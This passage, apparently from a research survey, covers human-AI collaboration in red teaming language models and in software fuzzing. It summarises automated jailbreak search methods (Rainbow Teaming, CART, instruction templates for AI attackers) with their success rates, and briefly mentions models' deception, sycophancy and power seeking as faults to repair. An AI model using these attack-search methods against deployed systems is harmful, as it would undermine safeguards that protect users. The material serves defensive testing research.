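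A red teaming tool might get more independent severity ratings from testers if it asked for them before showing the machine's. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews and the reviews themselves, in random order. The summary influenced people more when they saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them, so telling testers to be careful may not be enough. Opinions about dog leashes and cameras differ from judgments of harm, but asking for the tester's rating first would take almost no extra effort.

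### Learning from suggestions and getting stuck on them

The most interesting result for the order of testing is that the probes students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (17 of 132, or 12.9%) than in the unassisted one (11 of 248, or 4.4%). The gap is unlikely to be chance. Probes from the generator succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference between that rate and the 12.9% for students' own assisted probes could easily be chance.

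One explanation is that students learned from the suggestions. Several described this, including one who found it much easier to write probes after seeing how the generated ones worked. If so, AI suggestions can make people better attackers even when they don't use the suggestions directly. Practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly said that AI suggestions gave them new ideas even when they didn't follow them closely.

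There are two other explanations. First, the Detector and Report Generator also processed self-written probes, so a student who wrote the same probe in both sessions might have recorded a success only in the assisted one. Second, 33 students used only generated probes in the assisted session, so the 132 self-written ones came from the other 38, who may have been the more confident attackers. Comparing those 38 students' results with their own from the unassisted session would remove the second problem but not the first.

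Six students described the opposite effect, anchoring. One noticed that their own probes had begun to follow the style of the generated ones, and another wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. Twenty-four said the generator had helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own probes were more creative or effective. The generator's suggestions seem to have been more useful to students who had no idea where to start than to those who already had one.

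Learning and anchoring may well be the same process, since a student who copies the style of a good suggestion will succeed more often and explore less. A success rate doesn't measure the drop in exploration. To detect it, a researcher would have to check whether the whole class's probes became more alike, for instance by measuring how similar the self-written ones were in each session. Park and colleagues leave this question to future work. Their coverage figures can't answer it, because probes that use different strategies on different products may still share a style.

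### The analysis by order that is missing

Half the students tested with the helpers first, and half tested unaided first. If suggestions teach people to attack, the students who began with help should have done better in their unaided session than the others did. If suggestions anchor people, those students should have kept trying similar attacks. The paper reports neither comparison. Its appendix lists every student's successes in each session but not which session came first, so readers can't make the comparisons themselves.

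The omission also affects the headline result. Alternating the order cancels out the effect of practice only if both kinds of session help the next one equally. Students may well learn more from twelve minutes with the helpers than from twelve minutes alone. In that case, the unaided average includes students who had already learned from the helpers, and 4.0% is too high an estimate of what untrained students can do. The true benefit of help would then be larger than the published figure.

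A better test of sequencing would add up what each student found across both sessions and compare the two orders. The classroom experiment already met several conditions of the ideal one, since everyone had the same target and the same 24 minutes, and nobody repaired the assistant between sessions. But because people and machines searched together in the assisted session, the comparison would show only whether people should think for themselves before or after they get help.

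The answer would be imprecise. Only nine students succeeded unaided, and they would have to split about eight to one between the two orders for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Across both sessions, 36 students found something, and the share who did would have to differ between the orders by more than 20 percentage points. The number of different combinations each student tried might be more informative, because it is available for every student.

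### Earlier tools: AdaTest and AdaTest++

Four years earlier, Ribeiro and Lundberg at Microsoft had built a similar system, AdaTest, which they described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). In AdaTest, a person and a language model take turns. The person starts with a few tests on a topic. The language model (GPT-3 at the time) writes many more like them, typically 25 to 150 from each prompt, and the software runs them all on the target and ranks the most likely failures first. The person reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round. People can therefore start with tests the target passes and move step by step towards ones it fails.

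This is interleaved testing, and it worked well in two experiments. In one, ten experts tested a sentiment classifier and a text-completion model in eight-minute tasks, using AdaTest for some and an older template-based tool for others, in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The count excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates.

The other experiment had 24 participants with no technical background, who looked for harmless political statements that a content filter wrongly marked as toxic. For each of two topics, they worked alone for five minutes and then with AdaTest for ten. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Because they always used it second, practice could explain some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg set a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on the effect of practice, because people's unaided work improved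 by that much from the first topic to the second. That would still leave a fourfold gain from AdaTest.

Participants spent ten minutes with AdaTest between their two unaided periods, so the improvement reflected in the 2.5 figure combines ordinary practice with anything they learned from the tool's suggestions. Much the same is true of the better self-written probes in the classroom.

AdaTest could also widen a search. One bilingual volunteer looked for translations that got people's gender wrong. Working alone, the volunteer wrote sentences that combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, nearly all about relatives and jobs, and found 4 errors. With AdaTest, the volunteer found 32 errors, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This is only one person's result, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from anchoring.

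AdaTest gave people little control over the direction of its suggestions. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues built AdaTest++ to fix this (*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023). They watched six experts on algorithmic harm work and turned the experts' strategies into fill-in-the-blank requests, such as one for tests in a certain style about a certain subject. They also added a map of the topics covered so far and a "Not sure" option for answers that were hard to judge.

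Six industry practitioners then used the tool to test commercial models for 30 minutes each. They found about 0.8 failures a minute, similar to the rates in earlier AdaTest studies, and covered 26 topics between them. The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in one task and 64% in the other. There was no control group, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the tool helped.

The two tasks gave participants different starting material, which is relevant to handovers. Three participants received a list of 13 topics, some already containing tests, and the other three received only two sample failures.

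| What participants started with | Failures found per person | New topics created per person |
|---|---|---|
| 13 topics (sentiment classifier) | 27.6 | 3.3 |
| Two sample failures (question-answering bot) | 19.6 | 5.6 |

Participants with the list skipped open exploration and went straight to its topics. Those without one started from their own experience, such as a child's maths book lying nearby, and took more inspiration from the machine's suggestions as the session went on. The list seems to have led participants to more failures but fewer new directions, as one would expect if a handover anchors people. This is weak evidence, because each task had only three people and a different target.

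Rastogi and colleagues also saw confirmation bias. Once participants had a theory about what the model got wrong, some asked only for tests that would support it and did not save the ones the model passed. An AI tool that generates variations on request makes this easier.

### What practitioners needed before acting

Finding a failure achieves little unless someone can act on it. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who work at or with one online marketplace and evaluate AI systems there. During the interviews, the practitioners explored the students' reports in a dashboard that grouped the results by strategy, failure type and product.

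All four wanted an overview first, but they disagreed about what to look at next, so a single ranked list would not have suited all of them. One would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were. Another began with the most common failure and asked whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter around it. A third put severity ahead of frequency, which would have meant relying on ratings that the Detector may have inflated.

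They also needed to know what the testers had tried without success, because ten failures in 12 attempts call for a different response from ten in 1,000. The dashboard therefore included the unsuccessful probes. It also showed the tester's judgment and the Detector's side by side when they disagreed, which could have been a useful warning sign. But testers accepted the Detector's type of failure 96% of the time, so there were few disagreements to show.

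Practitioners' most practical request was to be able to replay an attack under the same conditions after a repair, to see whether it still worked. A written summary isn't enough for this, because the record has to include the goal, every message in order, the context, and the reason for calling the result a failure. A developer needs much the same information to turn a finding into a regression test. Park and colleagues would also record which parts a machine wrote and what the tester changed.

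Finally, the practitioners wanted to check the helpers themselves. They asked when someone had last updated the generator's strategies, and one worried that its probes would drift towards the average. Another said the job had changed from red teaming to managing the agents that do it. Records therefore need to include each helper's version as well as the target's. If reported failures fall after a repair, the shopping assistant may have improved, or somebody may have changed the Detector.

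## What automated attackers gain from human instructions and ideas

Human-first testing assumes that an automated attacker finds more when people have told it where to look or, in the earlier notation, that $A_H$ is a better set of flaws than $A$. The classroom helpers worked in the other direction, passing suggestions from machines to people.

People can direct an automated attacker in different ways. They can choose what kind of harm to look for, supply a method, such as a trick that has worked before, and judge the results by deciding what counts as a success and how bad it is. A human tester's report usually contains some of each, so a developer can't learn which part is worth paying for from a simple comparison of automation with and without human input.

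### How instructions change an attack

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Instructions for AI attackers usually open by assigning a role, while instructions for people usually open with an objective and often add rules about what not to do.

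To see how much these differences matter, the researchers changed only the attacker's instructions. They started with five templates from human red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's crowdworker study and Gray Swan's contest. A language model rewrote each template to name one of three risks (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only that risk, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added a particular poison.

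This produced 45 sets of instructions. The attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the responses. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Researchers assigned it |
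| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Researchers recorded it afterwards |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Came with the template |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Came with the template |

The researchers controlled only the risk and its level of detail. The averages imply that two of the five templates contained examples, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% is between two templates and three others that also differed in many other ways. The comparison between templates with and without definitions has the same problem. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate and that a formal definition makes a model more cautious. Both explanations are plausible, but five templates are too few to show either.

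The result on detail is firmer. Overall, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk broadly or specifically than when they used the middle level of detail. But the improvement from the middle level to the specific one came entirely from psychological harm, where success rose from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two risks, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm.

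A tester who gives the attacker a specific concern may well lower its success rate, but that isn't necessarily bad. With broad instructions, an attacker can drift towards whatever is easiest, as the attackers trained by Beutel and colleagues did. A specific instruction may direct it to the harm that the target's developer has guarded against most carefully. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with more detailed ones. A developer worried about poisons would learn more from the result with detailed instructions. The study did not measure severity, so we can't tell whether the extra successes under broad instructions were serious.

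### How large the effect is

About seven more attacks per hundred succeeded when the instructions included examples. An attacker without examples could make up that difference by making 50% more attempts, which may take very few extra resources.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their statistical model, changing the risk typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target typically shifts them by about 1.31. But all five targets were open-weight models, and none was a leading commercial model. When the researchers added an unnamed frontier model as a sixth target, the typical difference between targets rose to a factor of about 5.7.

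The frontier model resisted more attacks than the others, but the instructions had broadly similar effects on it, except that their length had no clear effect. When the researchers had a version of the frontier model rewrite the instructions and carry out the attacks, it succeeded more often than the original attacker, and the patterns for detail and length remained. Examples and definitions had effects in the same direction as before, but the researchers could no longer clearly separate these effects from other differences between the templates. Both effects became highly significant only when the researchers removed the term for those differences from their statistical model. Removing that term treats thousands of attacks based on five documents as much more independent than they are.

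The instructions more strongly influence where the attacker looks, which a success rate doesn't measure. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms nobody asked the attacker to look for.

### Categories that bound a search

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system in which this limit is easy to see. The system ran an automated search over a grid. The rows were ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the columns were ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 squares held the best attack found so far for that combination.

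In each round, a language model took an attack from one square and rewrote it to fit another. A judging model then compared the target's response to the new attack with its response to the attack already in the second square. Whichever attack drew the more harmful response was kept in that square.

A language model wrote the search's starting prompts from the risk categories alone, so the search did not need a collection of human attacks to begin. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked on two weaker models. These percentages cover only the best attacks in the grid, not everything the system tried, and the models are now very old. Two simpler versions did worse, one that did not build on its earlier attacks and one that rewrote attacks only within their own squares of the grid. An automated attacker can therefore use its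 own earlier attacks as starting points for new ones, even for different kinds of harm.

People had still chosen the grid's rows and columns and written examples of each attack style. The search could not add to their list of ten risks, however long it ran, so a full grid could look like complete coverage when it covered only what they had listed.

The grid also suggests a simple way to hand human findings over to automation. If a human tester discovers a new kind of harm, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, the developer adds a row, which gives automation ten new squares to fill. If the tester discovers a new way to attack, the developer adds a column, and automation tries the attack on every known risk. Either way, one human finding leads to at least ten searches, which is more than the developer would get by storing the tester's original prompt.

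Some researchers see human starting material as a constraint. *AutoRed* (2025) argues that relying on seed prompts limits what an attacker covers, and proposes an attacker that works without them. Deng and colleagues gave an automated attacker personas, which are descriptions of the person it should pretend to be. Expert personas fixed in advance raised the success rate but could reduce the variety of attacks. When a model generated personas during the search, both success rate and variety usually improved.

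### When researchers supplied the method

The most direct test of human ideas as a starting point comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme, though it involved repairing models rather than attacking them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner described teams of five AI agents that tried to fix ten known faults in small models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

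Each agent read a shared survey of published research, proposed a way to train the model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score combined results on several benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers then started one run from each idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it, but they could abandon it after a fair trial. Another 30 runs on the same seven faults started from whatever the agents chose. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

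A smaller experiment tested whether a variety of human ideas would help more than a single one. It covered only one fault, jailbreaks, and ran three kinds of team seven times each. In the first kind, the agents had no human idea. In the second, they all shared one, and in the third, each of the five agents had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error.

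The different ideas did widen the search at first. The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured their variety as entropy, which is higher when the methods are spread more evenly. If a share $p_i$ of recent methods belongs to family $i$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, while teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families.

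The human ideas cost more than the agents' model fees. The researchers paid $150 an hour, so eight hours of human work cost $1,200, while running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960.

### Why the result may not carry over to red teaming

The agents without a human starting point still had plenty of human ideas, because they had read the survey of published research. Chen and colleagues say that their experiment tests only whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That is weak evidence, but it suggests that human methods were useful and that the agents could find them in the literature.

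The experts' ideas may also have been too similar to what the agents would have tried anyway. An AI judge scored the novelty of the human ideas for sycophancy at 36 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. A tester who finds an unpublished flaw would give automated attackers information they couldn't look up.

The bigger difference is that repairing a known fault takes only one method that works, while red teaming needs to find many different flaws. If all the agents settle on the same family of methods, this does little harm to a repair, but a red teaming search will miss the flaws that other methods would find. The early variety that was wasted on the repair task might have been the most valuable part of a red teaming exercise.

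The agents also had a score to improve from the start, because people had chosen the faults and checked the benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that there is no benchmark for a fault nobody has noticed, and so no score to improve. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Human examples and human strategies as seeds

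The evidence from attack experiments is more mixed. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) reports that three randomly chosen sets of seed prompts led to similar success rates and variety against GPT-3.5. But all three sets came from the same pool, so the result shows only that the choice of examples from that pool made little difference. A pool that lacked a whole type of attack might have given a different result.

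Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, separated human examples from human strategies. They started with 1,000 prompts from a public contest in which people tried to get harmful images from innocent-looking requests, and drew seven general strategies from the contestants' explanations. Language models then wrote new prompts from the examples, the strategies or both, and three automated classifiers checked the resulting images.

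| Source of the prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | Flagged by Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the contest | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models given human examples | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Models given human strategies | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| Models given both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

The comparison of variety unfairly favors the combined set, which came out far ahead. It had about 27,650 prompts, while the original had 1,000 and the set based on strategies alone had 1,050, and a larger set will usually include more places. One of the seven strategies also told the models to swap one place for another, so some of the increase comes from the models following that instruction. Quaye and colleagues warn that expanding narrow human examples may repeat the examples' biases instead of finding anything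 new.

Quaye and colleagues stated the strategy behind an attack in words, so a model could apply it to a new subject. Their method offers a way to extend findings like DALL·E's visual synonyms, which are hard to multiply by rewording one example. Testers who explain why an attack worked may help automation more than testers who only send the prompt.

Old examples can still be useful starting points after they have stopped working. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using thousands of test cases, mostly from public benchmarks and catalogues of attacks on AI systems. One was to send the cases to a model unchanged. In the other, an automated attacker adapted them, using each result to choose what to try next. The adaptive search exposed a failure in a larger share of tests on every model with results for both methods. The gap was largest for agents that use tools,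 where the unchanged cases found almost nothing.

The adaptive search also found a higher average risk, on a scale that includes severity. But a test that finds no failure scores zero, so the average can rise just because failures become more common, not more serious. If every failure scores 3 out of 5, raising the failure rate from 5% to 20% raises the average from 0.15 to 0.60.

This experiment shows the value of adapting old cases but not the value of having them, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the same search without seeds. Their software can run without seeds, and it labels each test as replayed, adapted or expanded from a seed, or generated without one. A developer who compared $A_H$ with $A$ could use these labels to trace which findings came from the seeds.

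### Judging the result

People can also let automation choose the goal and the method, and only judge what it finds. For ordinary harmful content, a machine may judge about as consistently as a person. When Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 prompts and responses, people agreed with each other on 83% of them and with GPT-4 on 81%.

But the choice of classifier can change which approach looks best. In the image experiment, strategies alone ranked first according to NudeNet, which detects nudity, and last according to Stable Diffusion's filter, so someone had to decide which classifier measured the relevant harm.

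The choice of judge matters even more when its verdicts guide the search. Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven models as attacker and judge, with Kimi K2.6 as the target. The attacker accounted for about 74% of the variation in failure rates, and the judge alone for about 6%. Even so, with GPT-5.5 attacking, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each judge had scored a different search, so the gap reflects both how strict the judge was and where its feedback led the attacker.

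When six other models reviewed the same 282 cases, their judgments mostly agreed on whether a test had exposed a failure but agreed less on how risky the failure was. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer with little expert time should use it to judge severity after automation has identified the failures.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that receives only a goal in plain language. Another model writes its seeds and even the criteria for success, so the person only chooses the goal. If those criteria leave out the most dangerous part of the goal, nothing directs the attacker toward it, and someone who checks only the reported successes may never notice.

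## How people and machines take turns in software fuzzing

In the studies of human instructions and ideas, people mostly helped before the search began or judged it afterwards. Software testers have more experience of stepping in partway through, which they do in fuzzing, where a program is run on many altered inputs to make it crash. The work is interleaved and normally starts with the automated tool, called a fuzzer. When the fuzzer stops making progress, people find out why, help it past the obstacle and restart it.

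### How a fuzzer searches, and why it stalls

A fuzzer takes a few sample inputs and changes them at random. Extra code in the target program records which parts each input runs, a measure known as code coverage. The fuzzer keeps the few inputs that run new code and changes those in turn, so it gradually reaches deeper into the program. Some serious errors don't cause a crash, so testers also add automatic checks that expose them, as Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing* (2020).

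The search stalls at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of the input match a fixed value. There are $2^{32}$ possibilities, about 4.3 billion, so random guessing at 1,000 tries a second would take about 50 days on average. Coverage doesn't help, because a guess with three correct bytes runs the same code as a guess with none. Some fuzzers split the comparison into four single-byte checks. Each correct byte then counts as progress, so the fuzzer needs only about $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ guesses.

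Many conditions, known as fuzz blockers, are too complicated for this trick. Coverage usually stops rising within 24 hours, according to *Homo in Machina* (2022). People can help a fuzzer past these blockers, but *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) notes that analysing the fuzzer's results to guide this help takes a lot of work.

### People who supply inputs

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for systems that found and exploited bugs with no human help. The systems exploited 20 of the 82 programs written for the event. In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues adapted one of these systems so that it could send people requests for help.

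The resulting system, HaCRS, ran the whole process and treated people as one of its tools. Another tool, Driller, ran when the fuzzer stalled. It traced how the program handled an input, solved for an input that would satisfy the next condition, and passed that to the fuzzer. Driller can get past a single check, but it can't use the meaning of what the program displays, so HaCRS also sent programs to people, mostly workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Just over 300 took part, with no training in security.

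Each worker saw a short description of the program and examples of earlier sessions, which HaCRS had converted into readable text where it could. HaCRS also suggested words to try and listed messages that the program could display but nobody had yet triggered. The worker had to use the program in a way that ran new code, but didn't have to find or recognise a bug. Successful inputs went back to the fuzzer as seeds, and later workers could see the results.

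One program took pizza orders in a set sequence of crust, cheese and toppings. People covered 52% of its code, compared with 19% for automation, largely because they were familiar with ordering pizza.

| Who or what searched | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers | 0 | 47.2% |
| Untrained workers and five computer science students | 1 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 42.9% |
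| Fuzzer and Driller | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52.4% |
| Fuzzer, Driller and people | 56 | 53.5% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a handover can produce more findings than either side makes alone. In the earlier notation, $H$ contains at most one crashed program and $A$ contains 36, so people and automation working separately would have crashed at most 37 in total, but they crashed 56 by exchanging inputs. People added 20 programs whether or not Driller was running, and Driller added 8 whether or not people were helping, which suggests that they got past different obstacles.

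Coverage doesn't fully explain the gain. One program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. Workers used its gloomy opening message to guess the right kind of words to try, while the automated inputs were gibberish. Both sets of inputs covered about the same amount of code, but when the researchers ran the fuzzer for an hour from each set, only the human inputs led to the bug. The same happened with a calculator program. These two tests come closest to human-first fuzzing, but the researchers picked programs where they expected the human inputs to do better.

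*SandPuppy* (Paliath, Trickel and colleagues) cites the HaCRS study as showing that human help found more bugs while running less code. In the published medians, however, human help increased both the number of bugs found and the amount of code run.

The researchers paid workers about $2,000 across all their experiments, or at most about $100 for each of the 20 extra programs, not counting the work of building the system.

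The programs suited people, though, because the researchers kept only the 85 of 250 that a person could operate by typing text. They also counted programs that crashed, so a program with three bugs counted once, and every crash counted the same however much harm it could cause.

### People who redefine progress

Few people can type a sensible input for a program that reads compressed images or network traffic. *Ijon* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for people to help the fuzzer without writing inputs. An analyst adds an annotation to the program, usually one line of code, that changes what the fuzzer counts as progress.

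In a maze game, for example, the code has only a few branches, one for each direction of movement, and a fuzzer soon covers nearly all of them. After that, it treats an input that takes the player to within a step of the exit the same as one that leaves the player at the start. The annotation gives the fuzzer the player's coordinates, so it keeps any input that reaches a new square. With only a few hundred squares to explore, it can then find the exit. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where levels run from left to right, the annotation rewards moving the character as far right as possible, which lets the fuzzer complete levels.

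Aschermann and colleagues wanted analysts to write annotations only where automation had failed. The main fuzzer runs without annotations, and the analyst occasionally checks its coverage for a branch it can't get past. The analyst works out why it is stuck and writes an annotation for that obstacle alone. A second, temporary fuzzer uses the annotation, and once it gets through, the main fuzzer takes the successful input and carries on. According to the project's instructions, RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the other fuzzers ignore the intermediate inputs, so the annotation doesn't clutter the main search.

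The argument for running a fuzzer first is that it finds the easy bugs quickly, and the remaining bugs are those it can't find in its usual configuration. Many professional testers already ran a fuzzer first, then studied its coverage and adjusted it.

According to *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026), IJON found 10 bugs that four leading automated tools had missed in programs from the 2016 contest. The analyst doesn't always need to understand the program well. In one case, IJON triggered a bug within minutes although nobody had worked out how the program calculated the number involved. But these were hard cases that suited the method, so they don't show how often an annotation helps.

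### Hints given before the search

Vadayath and colleagues tried to measure that on a larger scale. They used real programs with planted bugs, most of them much like bugs developers had previously found in those programs. Within a day, a plain fuzzer had reached the locations of 72 of these bugs, though reaching a bug's location is easier than triggering the bug. The researchers annotated those locations and ran each version of the fuzzer ten times, for 24 hours each.

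The plain fuzzer triggered 38 of the bugs. It triggered 37 with annotations written by people and 34 with annotations written by language models. The human annotations led to two bugs that the plain fuzzer missed but lost three that it found, even though the people who wrote them knew exactly where the bugs were.

The annotations competed for runs, because a fuzzer can make only so many in a day and each annotation draws runs towards one place and away from others. In a library that reads XML files, the plain fuzzer reached the location of one bug nearly 7 million times. The fuzzer with human annotations reached it about 400,000 times, spent more runs on another bug, and triggered neither. In a different program, the annotated fuzzer triggered a bug after reaching its location 4 million times, then returned there about 60 million more times. An early hint can narrow a fuzzer's search much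 as an early suggestion can anchor a person.

Other hints gave the fuzzer almost no information about its progress. For example, one annotation tracked a variable that had the same value in 2,978 of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached it.

The researchers also tried annotating one bug at a time in a database program. This usually gave each location more runs, but it didn't reliably find more bugs or find them faster.

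Timing may partly explain the difference from the earlier success. Aschermann and colleagues waited for the fuzzer to get stuck and then annotated the obstacle. Vadayath and colleagues added every annotation before the fuzzer started, and they tested only bugs whose locations the plain fuzzer could already reach. Many of their annotations therefore addressed obstacles that the fuzzer could get past without help. A direct test would give the same analysts the same bugs and vary only when they wrote their annotations.

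### When to hand over

A fuzzer usually keeps finding bugs, but more and more slowly, so somebody has to decide when the next one is no longer worth the effort. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology for this kind of decision. An ecologist who has caught thousands of insects in a rainforest may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing method estimates this probability using the number of species caught exactly once.

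For testing, let $f_1$ be the number of distinct failures that have appeared exactly once in $n$ tests. The chance that the next test reveals a new one is then about

$$U(n) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by picking one of the $n$ tests at random and asking whether its result would be new to someone who had seen all the others. It would be new only if it was a failure that appeared in no other test, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ tests.

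Suppose an automated attacker has run 100,000 tests and 5 failures have appeared exactly once. It can expect a new failure about once every 20,000 tests. At 5 cents a test, that costs $1,000. If a person can find a new failure in 8 hours at $100 an hour, the cost is $800, so it is time to hand over. In general, with a cost of $c$ per test and a person who needs $h$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$, the developer should switch when

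$$\frac{c\,n}{f_1} > w\,h.$$

The result is less precise than it looks, because it rests on only 5 failures. With slightly different luck, the count might have been 3 or 8, and the estimated cost of the next failure the machine finds would be about $1,670 or $625. An estimate of $625 would favour carrying on.

Counting only the failures people find themselves can also underestimate what they contribute. The people in HaCRS crashed at most one program by themselves, so a rule based on their own finds would almost never have called on them. They were valuable because of what the fuzzer did with their inputs. A fair value of $h$ therefore has to include the failures that follow from a person's help, and a developer may only learn how many there are by trying a handover.

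Running an automated fuzzer for too long can be very expensive. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied nearly 300 programs using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again, but that each additional bug in a fixed time requires exponentially more machines. If the cost doubles each time, a developer who pays $1,000 for the next bug will pay $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000 for the three after it, or $15,000 for all four. If people could find four bugs at $800 each, the total would be $3,200, although people also run out of easy finds.

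Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in recorded runs. They assumed the machines could share results instantly, so real runs would need more computing power than they calculated. Their finding applies to a fuzzer whose method stays the same. A good hint or a new seed can make discoveries easy again for a while, so a developer should restart the count after each handover.

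The estimate can be useful before anything fails. A tester can count the paths that inputs take through the program, and the first input to cause a crash would normally take a new path. The chance of a crash on the next test is therefore no higher than the chance of a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this upper bound.

### Where the switching rule goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the next test will be much like the previous ones. Fuzzers already break this assumption, because they build on inputs that worked. Böhme tested the method on one such fuzzer, in runs totalling 8.2 months on six programs, and found the estimates reasonably accurate and better with more tests.

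An AI attacker that learns during the search can change its behaviour much more. If it settles on one successful trick, as the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues largely did, $n$ keeps rising while $f_1$ stays the same or falls, so the estimate approaches zero. That may be correct for this attacker, but it doesn't mean the target has few flaws left, and retraining the attacker could be cheaper than hiring a person. An attacker that has just discovered a new approach, on the other hand, may be about to do much better than its record suggests.

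The target can change too. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe how an analyst found the Stagefright bugs in Android's media software by running a fuzzer, fixing the bugs it found so that it could reach deeper ones, and running it again. This worked so well that developers eventually rewrote the whole library. But every repair changes the program slightly, so counts from the old version become less and less informative about the new one. For a language model, one round of training could make most of the old counts useless.

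The rule also weights every failure equally. In the example above, suppose that one in ten of the machine's new failures is severe, compared with half of the person's. Finding a severe failure then costs $10,000 by machine and $1,600 by hand, so the developer should have switched much earlier. If the proportions were reversed, the machine would be far cheaper and the developer should let it continue.

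### Models take the human turn

People helped fuzzers mainly by understanding what a program was for, and language models can now do some of that work. In the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, Vadayath and colleagues used GPT-4.1, already an old model, to write annotations. The fuzzer completed the same 18 levels as with the IJON researchers' annotations. It took about the same time on average, but individual levels took from a third of the time to more than four times as long. SandPuppy generates annotations without a language model, by tracking how a program's variables change during a first round of fuzzing.

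In DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that used language models to find and repair bugs in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted bugs and repaired 43.

DARPA gave the detection rate as 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. That rate matches a total of 63 challenges, the number reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known bugs, which makes the rate 77%, still a large improvement over the semifinal.

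The systems also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted, including one that the software's maintainers discovered and fixed independently. Such bugs are better evidence than planted ones because the organisers didn't choose their type or location.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. The switching rule requires the cost per new bug, which differs because successful tasks included patches as well as proofs that a bug existed, and several teams could succeed on the same bug. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successful tasks at that average, and the final produced 72 distinct bugs. That is about $5,000 per distinct bug, including the cost of the repairs.

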